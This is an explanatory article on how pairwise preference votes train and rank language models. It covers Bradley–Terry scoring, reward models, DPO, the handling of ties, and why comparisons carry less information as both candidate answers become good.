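# Selecting the Best Output When Every Candidate Is Good Enough

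## Comparing two answers, and what the comparison is for

Comparing two answers is one of the main ways developers train and test language models. A person, or another model, reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. Developers can use many such votes to teach a model what kind of answer people like, pick one answer for a user, or decide which of two models is stronger. Choosing is easy when one answer is plainly bad. As models improve, both answers are more often good, and a vote between them carries less information.

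Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue that a ten-year-old could understand. A model writes two correct, clear answers. Answer A compares light with waves on the sea, while answer B omits the comparison and is a little shorter. Of 100 judges, 52 prefer A and 48 prefer B. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 52 times in about 38% of trials, so the vote is weak evidence that A is better, but much stronger evidence that neither answer is far better than the other. Whether another 100 votes are worth paying for depends on how the comparison will be used.

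### How people collect comparisons

Each of the two answers is a candidate, and each judgement between them is a comparison, or vote. People often find it far easier to state a preference than to give calibrated scores, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, so developers ask for votes. Consistent scoring gets harder as the number of judges grows. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose pairwise votes for their public website because they could not hold a large crowd of users to one grading standard.

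The set-ups differ in detail. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) hired people to pick the better summary of a Reddit post. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) showed four answers at once, so that judges could compare several candidates after reading the prompt once. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) had crowdworkers talk with a model. At each turn the workers saw two replies, chose one, and continued the conversation from there.

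Preference data often loses much of what judges know about how far apart two answers are. Bai and colleagues let workers mark how strongly they preferred a reply, then dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a similar common practice in which judges rate their preference on a scale of five or eight steps, sometimes with ties allowed, and the developer reduces the rating to one chosen and one rejected answer. If each pair receives a single vote, a pair that would split judges 52 to 48 leaves the same kind of record as one that would split them 95 to 5.

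Votes also go out of date. According to Lambert, training works best on candidates from the model being trained or a close relative, so a developer with a stronger model needs fresh votes on that model's own answers. Two answers from the same good model tend to both be good. Lambert shows an example in which ChatGPT asked a user to choose between two replies with almost the same content. A serious effort to collect human votes can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Partly for that reason, language models now do much of the judging. Most popular public preference datasets use a strong model's judgments, though leading laboratories still consider human votes a competitive advantage.

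### From votes to scores

The win probability of a candidate is the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers it to the other one. To turn win probabilities into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every candidate a number for its quality and makes the win probability depend only on the difference between the two numbers. With *g* for this difference, the gap:

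P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where the gap is zero. Solving for the gap gives g = ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the win probability. If answer A's true win probability is 52%, its lead over B is ln(0.52 / 0.48), or about 0.08. The table converts other win probabilities to gaps, and its last column gives those gaps in Elo points, the unit used for chess ratings and many model rankings. A gap of 1 equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points.

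| Gap | Win probability of the better candidate | Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.08 | 52% | 14 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 35 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 347 |
| 3 | 95% | 521 |

Two properties of the model matter especially when the answers are good. First, its predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of them. A gap of 0.08 gives the same prediction whether both candidates are excellent or both are poor, and the scores can't show which is the case. Second, gaps add up, so if A beats B with 73% probability and B beats C with 73%, A must beat C with 88%. Real judges' preferences may not follow this rule. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when they don't, fitting the model to enough votes still yields the set of Bradley–Terry win probabilities closest to the judges' actual ones, with the most frequently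 compared pairs counting most.

Judges can vote on only a tiny share of the answers that a model will ever write. A reward model extends the scores to the rest. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In training it sees pairs on which somebody has voted, and for each vote it incurs a loss:

loss = −ln(win probability that the reward model gave to the chosen answer)

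where the win probability comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the difference between the reward model's two scores. That difference is the margin of the pair. It is an estimate of the gap, and it can be wrong. Suppose the reward model gives A a margin of 2 over B, and so predicts that A wins 88% of votes. A vote for A then costs it 0.13, and a vote for B costs it 2.13. Over all 100 votes on the sky answers, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 0.08, which is the gap that the votes imply.

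With one vote on the pair instead of 100, the loss has no such lowest point. It keeps falling as the margin in favour of the chosen answer grows, and the margin stays modest mainly because judges voted the other way on similar pairs. Lambert notes that developers usually make only one pass through the votes, to limit overfitting. The errors that remain matter most when the gap is small. Pukdee and colleagues point out that a reward model orders two answers correctly whenever the error in its margin is smaller than the true gap. An error of 0.1 can therefore reverse the order of the sky answers, but not the order of two answers with a true gap of 2.

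### Four uses of a comparison

**Choosing an answer.** In best-of-n sampling, a model writes *n* candidates for one prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Judges could instead choose by voting on the candidates directly. Bai and colleagues used a version of best-of-n to produce replies for their crowdworkers, most often with 16 candidates. Best-of-n does not change the language model, so the selection has to be repeated for every prompt. Lambert reports that chat services often use related techniques in their more expensive tiers, where they spend extra computation on each query.

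**Training through a reward model.** Here the reward model's scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The language model under training, which the literature calls the policy, writes an answer, receives the score, and shifts its probabilities towards answers that score well. Left alone, it would drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

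reward = r(y) − β · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

In this formula, r(y) is the reward model's score for answer *y*, π(y) is the answer's probability under the policy, π₀(y) is its probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the original model loses 2.3 β. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which is why the term is called the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use it because it discourages collapse onto a single kind of answer and keeps the policy's answers close to those on which the reward model was trained. Its strength varies a great deal. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and suspected they could have left the term out, but by Lambert's account the KL penalty is still the most common safeguard of its kind in 2026.

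**Training directly on pairs.** *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to train on pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from the known result that the policy maximising the penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so that shared term cancels. The policy's own probabilities can then replace the reward model's scores in the same loss as before. Each step of direct preference optimization (DPO) pushes towards a higher probability for the chosen answer and a lower one for the rejected answer. The push is stronger when the policy currently ranks the rejected answer higher.

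**Ranking models.** A vote between two answers is also a vote between the models that wrote them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how this works on Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models side by side, and then picks one answer, calls a tie, or rejects both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry score to each model, so the gap between two models' scores describes an average over whatever prompts visitors bring. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had collected more than 3 million votes by then. The same comparisons can also be used for training. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare two models in conversation, computed Elo scores from the results, and added the comparisons to their training data.

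### What a wrong vote costs

Suppose A really is the better of the two sky answers, by 0.08, but the deciding vote goes to B.

In best-of-n, picking the worse of two close answers does little harm. The user receives an answer that 48 of 100 judges would prefer, when the other 52 would prefer the alternative. The loss is 0.08 on the Bradley–Terry scale, affects one reader, and has no later effects. Choosing by coin toss would lose half as much on average. Anyone who does not mind losses of this size can leave the pair undecided, an idea statisticians formalized in the 1950s as the indifference zone.

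In training, votes on one prompt can also affect how the model answers others. The formula behind DPO shows how much a small reward gap can grow. With an illustrative β of 0.1 and an original model that writes A and B equally often, a gap of 0.08 in A's favor multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.08/0.1), or about 2.2. A policy trained all the way to the optimum would then write A 69 times for every 31 times it writes B. If wrong votes reverse the reward model's margin to −0.08, the policy would favor B by the same ratio. This matters little on this one prompt, because the answers are nearly equal. The greater risk is that the policy learns that shorter answers win, or that comparisons with the sea lose, and applies the lesson to prompts where the difference in quality is large. Lambert lists preferences for long answers and for certain kinds of formatting among the biases that pass from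 votes into models in this way.

DPO does not give doubtful labels less weight. Lambert remarks that it treats every pair with equal weight. It does push harder on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, but that push depends on the policy, not on how sure the judges were. At the start of training, the policy and the original model are identical, so every pair receives a weight of 0.5, whether judges would split 52 to 48 on it or 95 to 5. Later, the weighting can favour wrong labels. Once the policy has learned to rank a pair correctly with a margin of 2, a correct label on that pair has a weight of 0.12 and a wrong label has a weight of 0.88.

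A wrong vote does much less harm in a ranking of models, since thousands of others outweigh it, but small gaps matter there. If one model's answers beat another's in 52% of votes across all prompts, its lead is 14 Elo points, which may decide which model ranks higher on a leaderboard. The standard error of that percentage is 5 points after 100 votes, too large to detect the lead, but it falls to half a point after 10,000 votes, which is small enough to make the lead clear. No developer would collect 10,000 votes on two explanations of the sky, but a public website can collect that many on a pair of models.

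Someone who needs one good answer therefore has reason to stop collecting votes at a 52-to-48 split. For someone training a model on it, the same split is a doubtful label, and for someone ranking models, it may be a starting point. With a limited budget for votes, all three need to know which comparisons would still be informative and how many to collect.

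## What it means for two answers to be equally good

When judges split evenly between two answers, the Bradley–Terry model gives them equal scores. An even split can have four causes, and a chooser can safely take either answer only in the first two. The answers may be equal in quality. One may be better by too little to matter. One may be better by enough to matter, but the judges fail to notice the difference. Or half the judges may clearly prefer one answer while the other half clearly prefer the other.

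### Four causes of an even vote

Two answers can be equally good because they do not differ in quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for reward models, uses the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow". "Red" and "green" are both fully correct, so a judge who has to choose between them can only pick at random. Longer answers can be just as close. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) prints two answers to a question about Ninette de Valois's career. Both describe her as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet in London, and GPT-4 gave both a quality score of 8.5. Even so, the training dataset they come from lists one as preferred.

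**A difference too small to matter.** The sky explanation that mentions waves may really be better by 0.08, but a child who reads the other one loses almost nothing. Whether a difference is small enough to ignore depends on the chooser's tolerance, which is the largest shortfall from the best candidate that the chooser will accept.

Judges can miss a real difference between two answers. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a question about how US presidential elections work. One answer said that it did not know and suggested a Google search. The other was fluent and cited a government website, but it put the total number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250, when the true figures are 538 and 270. The reward model scored the false answer much higher. People had written this example by hand, while the reward model had been trained only on answers written by language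 models, which may explain why it failed so badly. In its two other confident errors on the same test set, it also scored a polished, misleading answer above an honest statement of ignorance.

That was a model's confident mistake, but the same inability to spot the error would split a vote among people evenly if both answers were fluent and only one had the right figures. Judges who did not check the figures would have no reason to prefer either answer. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check many facts, and found that they often preferred replies with broken web links.

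**Judges who disagree.** Judges can split evenly between two answers even when hardly any of them consider the answers equal. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a visitor to Search Arena, a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web, who typed only the word "Potatoes". One reply covered the history and nutritional value of potatoes, and the other covered cooking methods and varieties. The visitor preferred the reply about cooking, but the other reply scored higher on an automatic measure based on the facts in each. If half of a group of judges were planning dinner and half were writing a school report, they would split evenly between these two replies.

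### Checks that tell the causes apart

Collecting more votes of the same kind does not help much, because any of the four causes could produce a split of 5,000 to 5,000. Other checks can distinguish the causes, and the table shows the results to expect from each. These expected results are inferred from the definitions above, not from an experiment.

| Cause of the even vote | The same judge votes twice | Experts vote | Votes split by group |
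|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | Same choice about half the time | Even | Even in every group |
| Difference too small to matter | Same choice about half the time | Close to even | Close to even in every group |
| Difference that judges do not see | Same choice about half the time | Clear winner | Even, except in groups that know the subject |
| Judges who disagree | Same choice nearly every time | May also split | Different winners in different groups |

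Repeat votes detect disagreement. Each judge votes again some time later, with the two answers in swapped positions. If the overall vote is even, the expected share of judges who choose the same answer twice is:

repeat rate = 0.5 + 2 · Var(q)

Here *q* is a judge's own probability of choosing answer A, and Var(q) is its variance across judges. If every judge is guessing, *q* is 0.5 for all of them and the repeat rate is 50%. If half the judges choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, the variance is 0.16 and the repeat rate is 82%. A hundred judges are enough to tell these situations apart. Swapping the answers' positions keeps a judge who always picks the answer on the left from looking consistent.

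A high repeat rate shows that judges disagree, but not why. To find out, the developer has to split the votes by something that might explain them, such as what each judge wanted from the answer. Suppose 45 of 50 judges who want a recipe choose the cooking reply, but only 5 of 50 who are writing a school report do. The total is 50 to 50, but the sensible response is to find out what the user wants. Ambiguous prompts may cause many such splits, but the evidence is thin. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that the visitor's vote and the fact-based score picked opposite winners for 19% of ambiguous queries, compared with 14% of queries that called for reasoning. With 196 queries in one group and 288 in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

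Neither check reveals a difference that no judge can see. Judges who overlook a false figure choose as inconsistently as judges comparing equally good answers. People who know the subject, or ordinary judges with more time and reliable sources, can recheck a sample of pairs. If experts choose one answer nine times out of ten where the crowd split evenly, the difference was real. Simple agreement rates are harder to interpret. On about 320 pairs, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Two people who each pick the better answer 75% of the time, independently of each other, would agree on 62.5% of pairs. The reported figure could therefore mean that both groups often miss real differences, but it is equally consistent with the groups having different tastes.

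No number of votes can prove that a gap is exactly zero. If answer A gets 52 of 100 votes, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.31 to 0.48. Someone who tolerates gaps of up to 0.5 can stop there, because either answer is acceptable whether or not the true gap is zero. Choosing an answer therefore rarely requires distinguishing "no difference" from "too small to matter". Missing an error or overlooking a divide among the judges does more harm.

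### Equality does not carry over from pair to pair

Suppose an editor shortens the sky explanation one phrase at a time. Readers can't tell any version from the next, but they can easily tell the first from the last. If "equally good" means "too close to matter", then answer A can be as good as B, and B as good as C, even though A is better than C.

R. Duncan Luce described rankings of this kind in 1956 and called them semiorders. Li, Fan and Hong (2024), in *Efficient Budget Allocation for Large-Scale LLM-Enabled Virtual Screening*, build on the idea with two definitions, in which δ (delta) is the tolerance:

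- A and B are indifferent if their true scores differ by less than δ.
- A dominates B if A's true score is higher by δ or more.

Indifference does not always carry over from one pair of answers to the next. For example, if the tolerance δ is 0.5 and A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, then A and B are indifferent, as are B and C, because each gap is 0.4. But A dominates C because it leads by 0.8. In votes, A would beat B and B would beat C 60% of the time each, while A would beat C 69% of the time. Dominance does carry over, because if A leads B by at least δ and B leads C by at least δ, then A leads C by at least 2δ.

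This causes trouble for anyone who compares candidates one after another. A chooser who repeatedly replaces the current answer with one that seems "just as good" could lose 0.4 each time. After ten swaps the loss would be 4, and judges would prefer the original answer 98% of the time. To avoid this, the chooser has to compare each new answer with the best one seen so far, not with the latest replacement. Sorting answers into groups of equals fails for a similar reason, since B belongs with both A and C, which do not belong together.

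Li and colleagues use these definitions to judge rankings. In their main example, a language model repeatedly estimates what customers would pay for each of 3,240 laptop designs, and an algorithm picks a short list from the averages. They call the ranking of the short list good if every design that dominates another is ranked above it. Indifferent designs may appear in any order. A ranking is certain to be good if every average is within δ/2 of the true value, because two errors of that size can't reverse a difference of δ. In simulations with many alternatives, once the algorithm had found a good short list, it had usually ranked it well too, with almost no extra computation.

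The same standard could apply to sampled answers with estimated Bradley–Terry scores, though Li and colleagues did not test this. With a tolerance of 0.5, errors below 0.25 would be harmless. A developer could then report that A dominates C and leave B's position open, instead of paying for votes to settle an unnecessary full ranking.

### What a tie vote means

Some judges can declare a tie instead of picking a winner. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 20.4% of 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes were ties. Judges declare a tie when they have no clear preference, so if a pair of answers gets mostly ties, the judges probably aren't split into two opposed camps. But we can't tell from a tie alone whether the judge missed something.

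Rating systems usually treat a draw between two models' answers as evidence that the models are equally strong, so they lower the higher rating and raise the lower one. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on three datasets from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots: 106,000 votes on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that read images. Draws made up roughly 30–40% of each dataset. Four rating systems, including Elo and a version of Bradley–Terry, went through the votes in order, predicting each result as a win, loss or draw and then updating the two models' ratings. The study ran each system both with and without the updates for draws.

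Ignoring draws improved the predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though the systems still had to predict draws. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for Bradley–Terry. On the web-search votes, for example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen updates made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data. The gain is small but surprising if draws measure how close two models are.

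Tang and colleagues then looked for what predicts a draw. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If other prompts end in a draw 35% of the time, the easiest prompts do so 48% of the time. Highly subjective prompts were more likely to produce a winner. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect. Draws were less common only in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, and by just 4–11%.

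These findings concern the ratings of whole models, which average over many prompts, not the gap between two particular answers. A weak model and a strong one can both name the capital of France, and one of two equally rated models can write a good poem while the other writes a bad one. A draw can therefore be good evidence about the two answers even when it is poor evidence about the models.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues provide some evidence that ties tend to occur when the two answers are similar. For about 5,100 Search Arena votes, GPT-4.1 listed the facts that a good answer should contain, 12 or 13 on average, and scored each answer by how many it covered. When the visitor had voted for a tie, the difference between the two scores was most often close to zero. When the visitor had picked a winner, that answer usually had the higher score.

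The link is loose, though. The researchers also chose a cut-off of 7 percentage points, below which a difference in coverage should count as a tie. This is less than one fact on an average list, and they chose it because it divided the visitors' ties most evenly among "A better", "B better" and "equal". In roughly two thirds of the ties, then, one answer covered at least about one more fact than the other. Some of those facts were probably too minor to matter and visitors may have missed others, but the fact-based score does not distinguish between these cases.

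An overall tie can also hide differences that cancel out, as when one sky explanation is more vivid and the other is shorter. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses a language model to name the features on which two texts differ and the text that is stronger on each. Its statistical model assumes that the judge is more likely to mention a feature when the texts differ more on it. A feature the judge doesn't mention therefore counts as evidence of a small difference, with an allowance for features the judge seldom mentions anyway. In a test on 200 artificial cover letters, the method recovered all the features the researchers had planted. Judges of answers could vote feature by feature in the same way, which would show whether tied answers are equal on every feature or have different strengths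 that balance out.

### Two formulas for ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties. Chatbot Arena's developers dealt with them by counting each tie as half a win and half a loss. Two older extensions give ties a probability of their own. With *g* for the gap between A and B, the Rao–Kupper model of 1967 has:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + ν · e^(−g))

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + ν · e^g)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

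The parameter ν (nu) is at least 1 and controls how often judges call a tie. In effect, each judge forms a noisy impression of the gap and calls a tie if it is smaller than ln ν. This is a semiorder with random error added. Its threshold depends on what judges can tell apart, so it need not equal the tolerance δ, which depends on what the chooser cares about. If ν is 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

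The Davidson model of 1970 gives the three outcomes different weights:

P(A preferred) = e^(g/2) / D

P(B preferred) = e^(−g/2) / D

P(tie) = ν / D

where D = e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2) + ν. Here ν can be any positive number, and ties disappear as it approaches zero. Among votes that do pick a winner, the odds are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model.

The table compares the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 2 and the Davidson model with ν = 1. These values make both models predict that equal answers tie one third of the time. The columns show the predicted percentages of votes for the better answer, ties, and votes for the worse answer. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

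| Gap | Rao–Kupper: better / tie / worse | Davidson: better / tie / worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 33 / 33 / 33 |
| 0.08 | 35 / 33 / 32 | 35 / 33 / 32 |
| 1 | 58 / 27 / 16 | 51 / 31 / 19 |
| 3 | 91 / 7 / 2 | 79 / 18 / 4 |

The tie rate can help identify divided judges. Suppose half of the judges see a gap of 3 for A and the other half see a gap of 3 for B. Their votes split evenly, but under the Rao–Kupper model only 7% are ties, compared with 33% for equal answers. A developer who knows how often these judges normally declare ties can spot likely disagreement without asking anyone to vote twice. This isn't possible if every judge has to pick a winner, because there are no ties to count.

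Forced choices also distort the measured gap in quality between two answers. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) calculate this error in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assuming that judges follow the Rao–Kupper model and pick at random when they would have preferred a tie. With a true gap of 1 and ν, which sets how readily judges call ties, at 2, the better answer receives 58% of votes plus half of the 27% that would have been ties, or 71%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those votes gives a gap of 0.90. With ν at 5, the measured gap falls to 0.58.

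Discarding ties can instead overstate the gap. In the same example with ν at 2, the remaining votes divide 58 to 16, and the fitted gap is 1.31. If judges follow the Davidson model instead, dropping ties leaves the gap at exactly 1. Bai and colleagues removed the weakest preferences from their data, so they may have exaggerated some gaps, depending on how their crowdworkers decided that a preference was weak.

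Neither formula fits Chatbot Arena's ties well with a single value of ν. Ameli and colleagues found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. When they let ν vary with the pair of models, computing it from numbers estimated for each model, the errors fell by a factor of about 100. Some pairs evidently tie much more or less often than their scores would suggest, which agrees with what Tang and colleagues found. Ameli and colleagues' method doesn't take the prompt into account, though, so it can't separate models that write similar answers from models that were given easy questions.

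### What training on ties has gained

If a dataset records an equal pair as a win for one answer, DPO pushes the policy towards that answer even though it is no better. Guo and colleagues changed the DPO loss to prevent this. Their method, TODO, uses the Rao–Kupper formula but replaces the gap with the policy's own margin between the two answers. For a tied pair, the loss is −ln P(tie), which is lowest at a margin of zero, so training pulls back a policy that has come to favour either answer and gives no push to one that treats them as equal. For a pair with a winner, the loss pushes for a somewhat larger margin than DPO does.

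The researchers trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, on sets of 20,000 pairs with between 0 and 30% ties. A pair counted as tied if both answers had the same quality score. They also trained Mistral-7B on human votes from Chatbot Arena and measured how often it ranked new pairs correctly:

| Training data for Mistral-7B | DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
| Model-scored pairs, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
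| Model-scored pairs, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Human votes, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Human votes, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Adding ties lowered DPO's accuracy on both kinds of data. Ties helped TODO with the human votes but slightly hurt it with the model-scored pairs. When the data contained ties, TODO beat DPO by only one or two percentage points.

On six general tests of knowledge and reasoning, TODO averaged higher than DPO whatever share of the training data was ties, but the reason is less clear. Its largest lead was with Mistral-7B, 71.0% to 66.2%, and came from training data with no ties, so much of that advantage must come from the larger margin TODO requires on ordinary pairs. For Llama 3-8B, TODO's best average was 71.1%, the same as before any preference training.

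Liu and colleagues tried a similar method on Bai and colleagues' data, which contains more than 160,000 pairs but no recorded ties. They asked two language models which pairs were equally good. Llama 3-70B marked 847 and Qwen2-72B marked 3,553, about four times as many. Both numbers are small, perhaps partly because Bai and colleagues had already removed the weakest preferences. Liu and colleagues then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on different mixtures of tied and untied pairs. The more ties the mixture contained, the more often the tie-aware version beat ordinary DPO. The gains were smaller when Qwen supplied the labels and Llama judged the results.

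Liu and colleagues also tried correcting for missing ties without new labels, by using their formula for the distorted gap to adjust the DPO loss. The resulting model beat the ordinary DPO model in 56% of decided comparisons when Llama was the judge and 54% when Qwen was. The improvement is again small, and no people took part in the labelling or judging. Both groups worked with models of at most 8 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence of how much the strongest models of 2026 would gain.

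Training on ties that come from a model's scores is also risky. Liu and colleagues show pairs from Bai and colleagues' data on which ten reward models gave an average margin close to zero, and suggest that people would often call such pairs ties. In one pair, both replies to a request for a running routine only ask what kind the user wants. In another, about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, one answer lists several interpretations, while the other digresses into general remarks about poverty. A reader who knows the book might well have a clear preference. Labelling that pair a tie would teach the policy to ignore a difference that the reward models did not detect.

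### Testing whether a reward model respects ties

*RewardBench 2*, by Malik and colleagues, includes a section called Ties that tests how reward models treat equally correct answers. It has 102 prompts, each with several correct answers and some wrong ones. For example, a prompt that asks for a color of the rainbow has seven correct answers. A reward model is graded on whether it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

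Suppose a reward model gives "red" a score of 2.0, "green" 1.8, "violet" 1.5 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.5. The correct answers' scores differ by at most 0.5, and the lowest is 1.0 above brown's, so the model meets both requirements. If red's score rises to 4.0, the order is still right, but the spread among correct answers grows to 2.5. The score now depends more on which correct color is given than on whether the color is correct. The model would predict that judges prefer red to violet 92% of the time, and best-of-n sampling would pick red whenever it was among the candidates.

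In the published results, models that are good at finding the best answer are not always good at handling equally good ones. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average across all six parts of the benchmark but scored 81.2 on Ties, while a model with a lower average scored 90.6, the best Ties score in the same list of leading models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, scored 92.1 on the part that tests whether answers stay on topic but 67.2 on Ties. These results are from 2025, and newer reward models may do better.

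The prompts in Ties have short answers that are easy to check, so they cover only the simplest form of equality. They do not test whether a reward model can recognize that two explanations of the sky are equally good. The standard is also relative, so a reward model can meet it and still reduce variety in training. In the first rainbow example, "red" scores 0.5 higher than "violet". With β at 0.1, as in the earlier sky calculation, a fully trained policy would write "red" about 148 times as often as "violet". To keep that ratio below 2, the reward model would have to score the two answers within 0.07 of each other.

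## Evidence that comparisons weaken as answers improve

Saturation is the decline in what a further comparison teaches as the compared answers improve. Nobody measures it directly, but the idea rests on three claims that researchers can check:

- Fewer answers are unacceptable, so fewer votes do the easy work of rejecting one.
- Judges and reward models agree less often about the pairs that remain.
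- Further training on comparisons improves the model less.

Any of these can be true without the others. A model could stop making obvious errors while judges still agreed about which of its two proofs was clearer. Training could keep working even when judges disagree about most pairs, if there are enough pairs for the disagreements to average out.

### Unacceptable answers have become rarer

In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk about Chatbot Arena's data, Gostev (2026) tracks how often visitors rated both answers bad in battles between the top 25 models. The rate was about 17–20% before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, and to about 9% in the most recent data.

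The improvement varied by task. On software prompts from expert users, the rate fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Mathematics started at about 25–27% and improved a great deal. Creative writing and expert prompts in medicine, finance and law improved less.

The "both bad" rate excludes pairs with only one bad answer, because visitors vote for the other answer. If the two answers in a pair failed independently, a "both bad" rate of 9% would mean that 30% of answers were unacceptable (0.3² = 0.09) and that both answers were acceptable in 49% of pairs. The same calculation for the earlier rate of 17–20% gives about a third of pairs. Both models probably tend to fail on the same hard prompts, in which case the share of pairs with two acceptable answers was higher than these estimates in both periods.

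Gostev points out that people now ask for harder things and expect more, which would hide some of the models' progress. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, reports a substantial rise in coding prompts and in hard prompts, with about 37% of prompts counted as hard. Part of that rise may come from the labelling, because the site had switched to a new model for sorting prompts. In tests, the new model recognized 60% of hard prompts, compared with 49% for the old one.

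Visitors' standards may have risen too. Chen and colleagues tested whether changes in prompts, models and the site's interface could explain a rise in "both bad" votes during the period they studied, and they attribute the rest of the rise to stricter visitors. In their data, 17.0% of all votes rejected both answers, which is compatible with Gostev's 9% because their data included battles with weaker models. However, they reached their explanation by elimination, so an unmeasured change in the prompts would look the same as a change in the visitors' standards. In either case, the "both bad" rate measures answers against what visitors expect at the time, not against a fixed standard.

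Fewer bad pairs do not necessarily mean more ties, because votes that used to reject both answers may have become clear wins. The site has no separate vote for "both good", and LMArena's post gives no tie rate. Ameli and colleagues found 20.4% ties in votes collected by 2024. Chen and colleagues count 18.7% ties and a winner in 64.3% of votes. The tie rate has therefore not visibly grown, although the two studies may have counted ties differently.

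Ties may still become more common as leading models become closer in quality. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compares tie rates for different pairs of models on Chatbot Arena. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs with enough votes, but 21.1% for pairs whose non-tie votes split almost evenly. This conflicts with the finding by Tang and colleagues that draws depend on how easy the query is and hardly at all on the gap between the models' ratings. Tang and colleagues looked at single votes, while the 2026 paper looked at totals for each pair of models, which may explain some of the conflict but probably not all of it.

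### Agreement falls as the gap narrows

If *p* is the win probability of one answer, two judges drawn at random agree when both choose that answer or both choose the other:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Two judges agree 79% of the time when the gap between two answers on the Bradley–Terry scale is 2, 61% when it is 1, and only 53% when it is 0.5, close to the 50% expected by chance. Low agreement, like an even vote, can occur because judges are guessing or because they have opposed tastes.

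A developer could measure saturation by having two judges vote on each of 400 pairs and recording how often they agree. The agreement rate would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to tell 61% from 53%. Repeating the test with the same prompts and judges for each new version of the model would show whether agreement falls as the answers improve. None of the studies below holds both the prompts and the judges fixed, so each provides only partial evidence.

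Bai and colleagues made an early measurement of this in 2022, using a reward model rather than a second judge. They kept only the test pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and checked how often the reward model preferred the answer the crowdworker had chosen. Accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest three reasons: telling sophisticated answers apart may take more ability, their data contained few excellent answers to learn from, and two high-scoring answers usually have closer scores than two answers picked at random.

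A larger reward model might help with the first reason, and more votes on excellent answers might help with the second, but nothing can fix the third, a gap that really is small. The experiment can't separate these reasons, and a fourth effect may also contribute, because choosing pairs by the reward model's own scores also selects answers that it overrates.

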